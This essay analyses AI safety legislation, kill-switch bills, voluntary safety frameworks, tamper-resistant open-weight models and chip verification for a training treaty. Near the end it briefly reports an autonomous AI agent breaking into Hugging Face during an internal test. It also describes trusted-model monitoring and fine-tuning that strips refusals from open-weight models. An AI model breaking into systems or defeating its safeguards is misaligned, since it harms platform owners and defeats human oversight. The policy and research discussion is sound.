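The Chip Security Act gained support by leaving out the argument that advanced AI is dangerous. That was a sensible compromise if no law openly aimed at dangerous AI could pass, but three states passed such laws while the chip bill was waiting in Congress.

### Is AI legislation deadlocked?

The best-known failure is California's SB 1047, which would have made developers guard against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill passed both houses, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. The blogger thezvi had called it "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" in *Guide to SB 1047*.

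Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, and other states followed.

| State law | Timing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
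| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

thezvi's forecast has held up better than this list suggests. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and SB 53 does not. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it away. The states have been willing to make companies disclose what they are doing, and much less willing to stop them from doing it.

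Congress has done less. Legisletter's *AI Regulation* points to one AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which bans nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. Congress has not passed safety rules for the most capable models or stopped the states from passing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans were trying again that November to preempt state enforcement (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

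President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

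However, pressure can weaken a law without a court ruling. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the act with a version that EPIC says removes many safety and testing requirements.

In Congress, preemption (the overriding of state laws) has become part of the bargain for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who followed it with the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes annual audits, incident reports and federal power to suspend a dangerous model. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers in those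 areas. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road". After Democrats won the House, Trahan instead proposed a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. But public support for action may not end a political deadlock, since background checks for gun buyers have had larger majorities for years. A poll about the pace of AI also doesn't show which law people would accept.

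A federal law on transparency and audits looks delayed rather than deadlocked. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that lawmakers have become more willing to regulate AI, though they may not do so quickly. Democrats will hold both chambers from January, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), but the president can still veto their bills. A limit on how capable AI may become is much further off. The claim that AI law can't pass is therefore a good reason to look for a substitute for that limit, but not to give up on disclosure.

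### Whether safeguards help or hinder the law

Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, study verification so that governments could check compliance with an agreement if they ever wanted one. The argument for starting early is that leaders might become willing after a frightening accident, but that willingness might fade before anyone could design a secure chip and install it in enough data centers.

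Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, is more interested in what companies can do without government action. In *Ten People on the Inside* (2025), he imagines a company racing ahead with only about ten employees who take the danger of a misaligned model seriously. They cannot halt development, but they could install protections that need few resources and little work from their colleagues. For example, a weaker, trusted model could check everything a stronger one does and alert a person to anything suspicious. This would help even if no legislature acted, provided that the company's managers allowed it.

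Companies now ask for both safeguards and laws, at least in public. In September, OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national requirements while working with competitors on "industry-led standards", according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). There is some reason to be wary, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly.

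Critics of technical solutionism, the habit of treating political problems as engineering ones, object to who makes the decisions. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023) that technologists alone should not decide which harms count or whose values a safe system should follow. Roel Dobbe's *AI Safety Is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) draws on system safety, a discipline that grew out of accidents in fields such as aerospace. Its lesson is that a sound component can still cause a disaster if the organization around it has bad incentives or weak oversight.

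Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) applies a similar criticism to "guardrails". For instance, Google commits to "responsible development" without saying who defines responsibility. The essay recommends returning to Langdon Winner's work. Its criticism is fair when applied to vague promises, but weaker when applied to a device with a published specification.

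Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, is more concerned about losing pressure for legislation. She argued in 2023 that the AI safety field had put its effort into technical research and quiet influence and neglected the public, whose support could win a pause.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) catalogues many tools that engineers could build, and it accepts much of the first criticism. It warns against technosolutionism and presents the tools as support for political decisions. This is a good reply to the charge of naivety, but it doesn't fully answer Lazar and Nelson, because the choice of tools influences which laws are practical. For example, a chip that counts operations makes a limit on operations easy to enforce, but it doesn't help someone whose main worry is discrimination.

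Elmore's concern is harder to assess. The experiments on nudges give it some support, but they tested taxes and default settings rather than AI policy. Researchers could run a similar, inexpensive experiment on AI by telling half the participants about companies' safeguards, then asking all of them whether they support a licensing law.

### SB 1047 and the "kill switch"

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". In the final version, this meant being able to stop the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The developer's own safety plan would have described when it would do so, and the bill did not give officials a way to trigger a shutdown directly. According to a California State Assembly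 analysis, operators of large computing clusters would have had a separate duty to be able to cut off resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model.

Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it "light-touch" in Fortune (2024). The state's chamber of commerce called the shutdown duty for cluster operators a "kill switch" in CalChamber (2024). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, used the same phrase about models in an essay for Fortune (2024). She argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if someone could shut it down.

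By then Wiener had narrowed the clause. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that amendments limited key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", so a copy on someone else's computer was exempt. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the scope of the kill switch among several provisions that opponents had misrepresented. Li's worry still applied to businesses that used a model through the developer's servers, because a shutdown would cut them off.

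The amendment also shows how little a shutdown clause can do. A developer can easily stop a model on its own machines but not a stolen or downloaded copy. Semafor reported that many AI researchers considered a required kill switch unrealistic.

The kill switch clause was probably not why Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His veto message objected mainly that the bill singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them. But California has not revived the idea. LaCasse points out that the two AI safety bills Newsom signed in 2026 deal with independent assessments and auditors, and that neither contains a kill switch.

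In Congress, supporters have adopted their opponents' phrase, "kill switch." Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

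The act might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Two days before the act was introduced, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The act covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing.

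The FRONTIER Act's version is better designed. It covers development and internal use as well as released models. To issue a final order, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find in writing that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would expire after 90 days without a new finding. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court. These terms answer most of the questions that *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) raises about who could stop an AI system, what the order would stop and when it would be justified.

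The phrase "kill switch" still attracts hostility. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". But two politicians from different parties thought the phrase would help sell their bill, which suggests that a hostile name matters less than the fight over cars implied. Drivers hear the phrase as a threat to something they own, whereas an AI kill switch would stop a company's machine, and many voters may fear that machine more than the official who could shut it down. Congress has not passed the bill, so the name's appeal remains unproven.

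### Safeguards for models that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. A user can then fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Researchers have therefore tried to make models resist this tampering.

Early methods trained a model against simulated attacks. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues reported that such safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Within months, Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat them.

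O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) got much better results in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about biological threats from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation required and did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood.

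That sounds like a formidable barrier, but the computing it represents is cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

**6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations**

One H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed could do this in about nine hours. The main obstacle is collecting that much relevant text and knowing how to use it, which would stop a casual troublemaker but probably not a government laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put that information in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

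Later work has improved the methods without removing the weakness. In December 2025 Shilov and colleagues confined dangerous knowledge to particular parameters, which they then deleted. Restoring the knowledge took an attacker about seven times as many fine-tuning steps as with an earlier unlearning method, though the models were very small. *TamperBench* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on examples of people bypassing its refusals, was usually the most damaging.

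A developer can filter its training data without legislation, which makes filtering an attractive technical substitute. But the earlier formula for a device's benefit does not apply to filtering. Putting a safety switch on nine out of ten heaters prevents about nine-tenths of the injuries it would prevent if every heater had one, whereas an attacker can avoid filtering by downloading the one comparable model in ten that lacks it. Filtering therefore achieves little against determined people until nearly every capable open-weight model has it, and only governments could require that.

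### Promises instead of devices

Companies' voluntary safety frameworks are policies rather than devices, but they are worth comparing with technical substitutes for laws because they too are meant to provide some of a law's benefit while needing very few people to agree. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, describes tests for them and commits the company to stronger protections once a model has those abilities.

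Anthropic published the first prominent framework in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. At a summit in Seoul the next May, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead".

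Kaplan's argument is reasonable if the competitors would be more reckless, but it was foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. If a few people can adopt a policy without a vote, they can also drop it without one, and they are most likely to do so when it becomes hard to keep. Smith & Wesson's commitments to the Clinton administration lapsed similarly after the company changed owners. A lock built into a product at least stays in the units already sold if the company later changes its policy.

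Voluntary frameworks do not seem to have crowded out legislation in California. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Several companies were already doing so, which made it harder for them to call the requirement unworkable. But SB 53 lets each company write its own promises and change them, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so it would not have stopped Anthropic from removing the pause. The FRONTIER Act would go further by letting a federal official set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

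Governments can also use voluntary arrangements to keep rules from the public. In August 2026 the White House gave a handful of companies the details of a voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models, but did not publish them. LaCasse reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked for the framework's terms, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for them. Without the terms, the public could not contest the rules or judge whether they were strict enough.

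### Verification for an international limit on training

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors would track AI chips to enforce the ban. Governments and charities could pay to develop the verification tools now, before any country has agreed to such a limit.

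The premise of political deadlock is easy to accept for AI. The United States and China are not close to a treaty limiting AI training, and American legislators have not passed even a domestic limit.

The benefit of verification tools is harder to estimate, because they prevent nothing until there is an agreement to verify. Suppose the tools take five years to build and install, and an opportunity for a treaty, if one comes, opens at a random time in the next ten years and lasts for two. If work starts now, there is a 70% probability that the tools will be ready before the opportunity closes. Each year of delay lowers this by ten percentage points, and if work starts only when the opportunity appears, the tools will never be ready in time. If there is a 10% probability that the opportunity will appear at all, starting now gives a 7% probability of having the tools when leaders want them.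 That seems well worth the cost of a research program. A basic treaty would not have to wait for new chips, though, because inspectors could start visiting data centers sooner.

Running at 40% of peak speed, about 80 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. Verifying a limit that low would therefore require inspectors to find very small hidden groups of chips. A higher limit would be much easier to verify, but it would also permit more dangerous models.

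Technical safety mechanisms can be built with only money and engineers, but putting them into effect requires the consent of the same rival governments that would have to agree to a treaty. Building them therefore postpones the political problem rather than avoiding it.

Nuclear testing shows what that postponement can achieve. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The American government was already funding research on detecting explosions with seismometers, and countries later built a worldwide monitoring network that has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Good verification removed one objection to a comprehensive ban, but it did not win enough votes in the US Senate, which rejected the comprehensive test ban treaty in 1999. That treaty is still not in force.

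Verification tools are unlikely to crowd out a treaty, since they do little without one. The bigger danger is that a government will use them for something else first. Promoting chip tracking as a way to stop smuggling has already given Beijing a reason to distrust it. Researchers could reduce this risk by involving Chinese engineers from the start and publishing the designs.

The treaty's legitimacy would depend on details that its supporters should settle before the hardware:

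| Question | What a treaty on training could offer | What would remain difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes the limit? | Governments sign and ratify it | Other countries' laboratories need the same chips but may have no say |
| Can people see it? | The limit and the designs of the devices are public | Inspection records contain trade secrets |
| Can they contest an error? | A technical panel rules within days | Rival governments have to trust the panel |
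| Who can change it? | The members, at regular reviews | A few members could block a needed change |

In 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a way to prevent favoritism. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed an approval every week. The approval would cover all of the chips or none, so nobody could use it to disable one rival. But if it were withheld, a laboratory running a climate model would lose its chips too, and it could not appeal for an exemption. The FRONTIER Act's targeted orders are fairer to innocent users like that laboratory, though they are also easier to abuse.

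Backlash would depend mostly on whether the mechanism reports a failed check or disables the chip. If one chip in 10,000 wrongly fails a check each day, a data center with 100,000 chips would have ten false alarms daily. Staff can deal with ten questions from an inspector, but if each alarm stops a chip, the alarms could interrupt a training run ten times a day. Data centers are used to some interruptions, and Meta reported 419 unexpected ones in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Operators would be much less forgiving if a hospital's AI service failed as well.

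Trials at willing data centers would let operators find such faults before a mandate, a chance the makers of the seat-belt interlock never had. The most serious remaining problem is that the system could be extended to new uses. If a treaty body can update the chips' software, it can also add new restrictions, so the treaty should require members to approve any new use. Critics would probably call the system a kill switch whatever it did, but if the device could only report, its defenders could truthfully deny it.

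### Where guns and filters are poor guides

Few companies make or buy advanced AI chips in quantity, so an AI safeguard could spread much faster than a smart gun. This concentration also gives Nvidia far more influence over the rules than any gun dealer or filter company had.

The American chip trade also has no voting constituency comparable to the tens of millions of gun owners, although AI's many users might become one if a safeguard regularly interrupted their work. Courts matter less to chip controls than they did to filters because a limit on computing does not single out particular ideas as the Communications Decency Act did, though developers may still argue that it restricts speech.

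International competition makes it harder to win support for AI safeguards. A country that limits its own AI developers may fear falling behind a hostile country, a risk New Jersey would not have run by requiring smart guns. A national safeguard can therefore lose support even among people who believe it would work.

The benefit of an AI safeguard is also harder to measure. Researchers could estimate a smart gun's benefit from past shootings, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once, with no earlier cases to count. Partial protection may also achieve less. A filter that blocks half of the pornography a child would otherwise see does some good, while a safeguard that stops half of the companies from building an uncontrollable system may only change who builds it first. It could still delay that system, and the delay would be much more valuable if governments used it to pass a law.

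Finally, engineers who design AI safeguards have to plan for users who tamper with them, as gun makers do. Unlike gun makers, they also have to plan for AI agents that might find a weak point and try to defeat the safeguards on their own, as the Hugging Face breach suggests.
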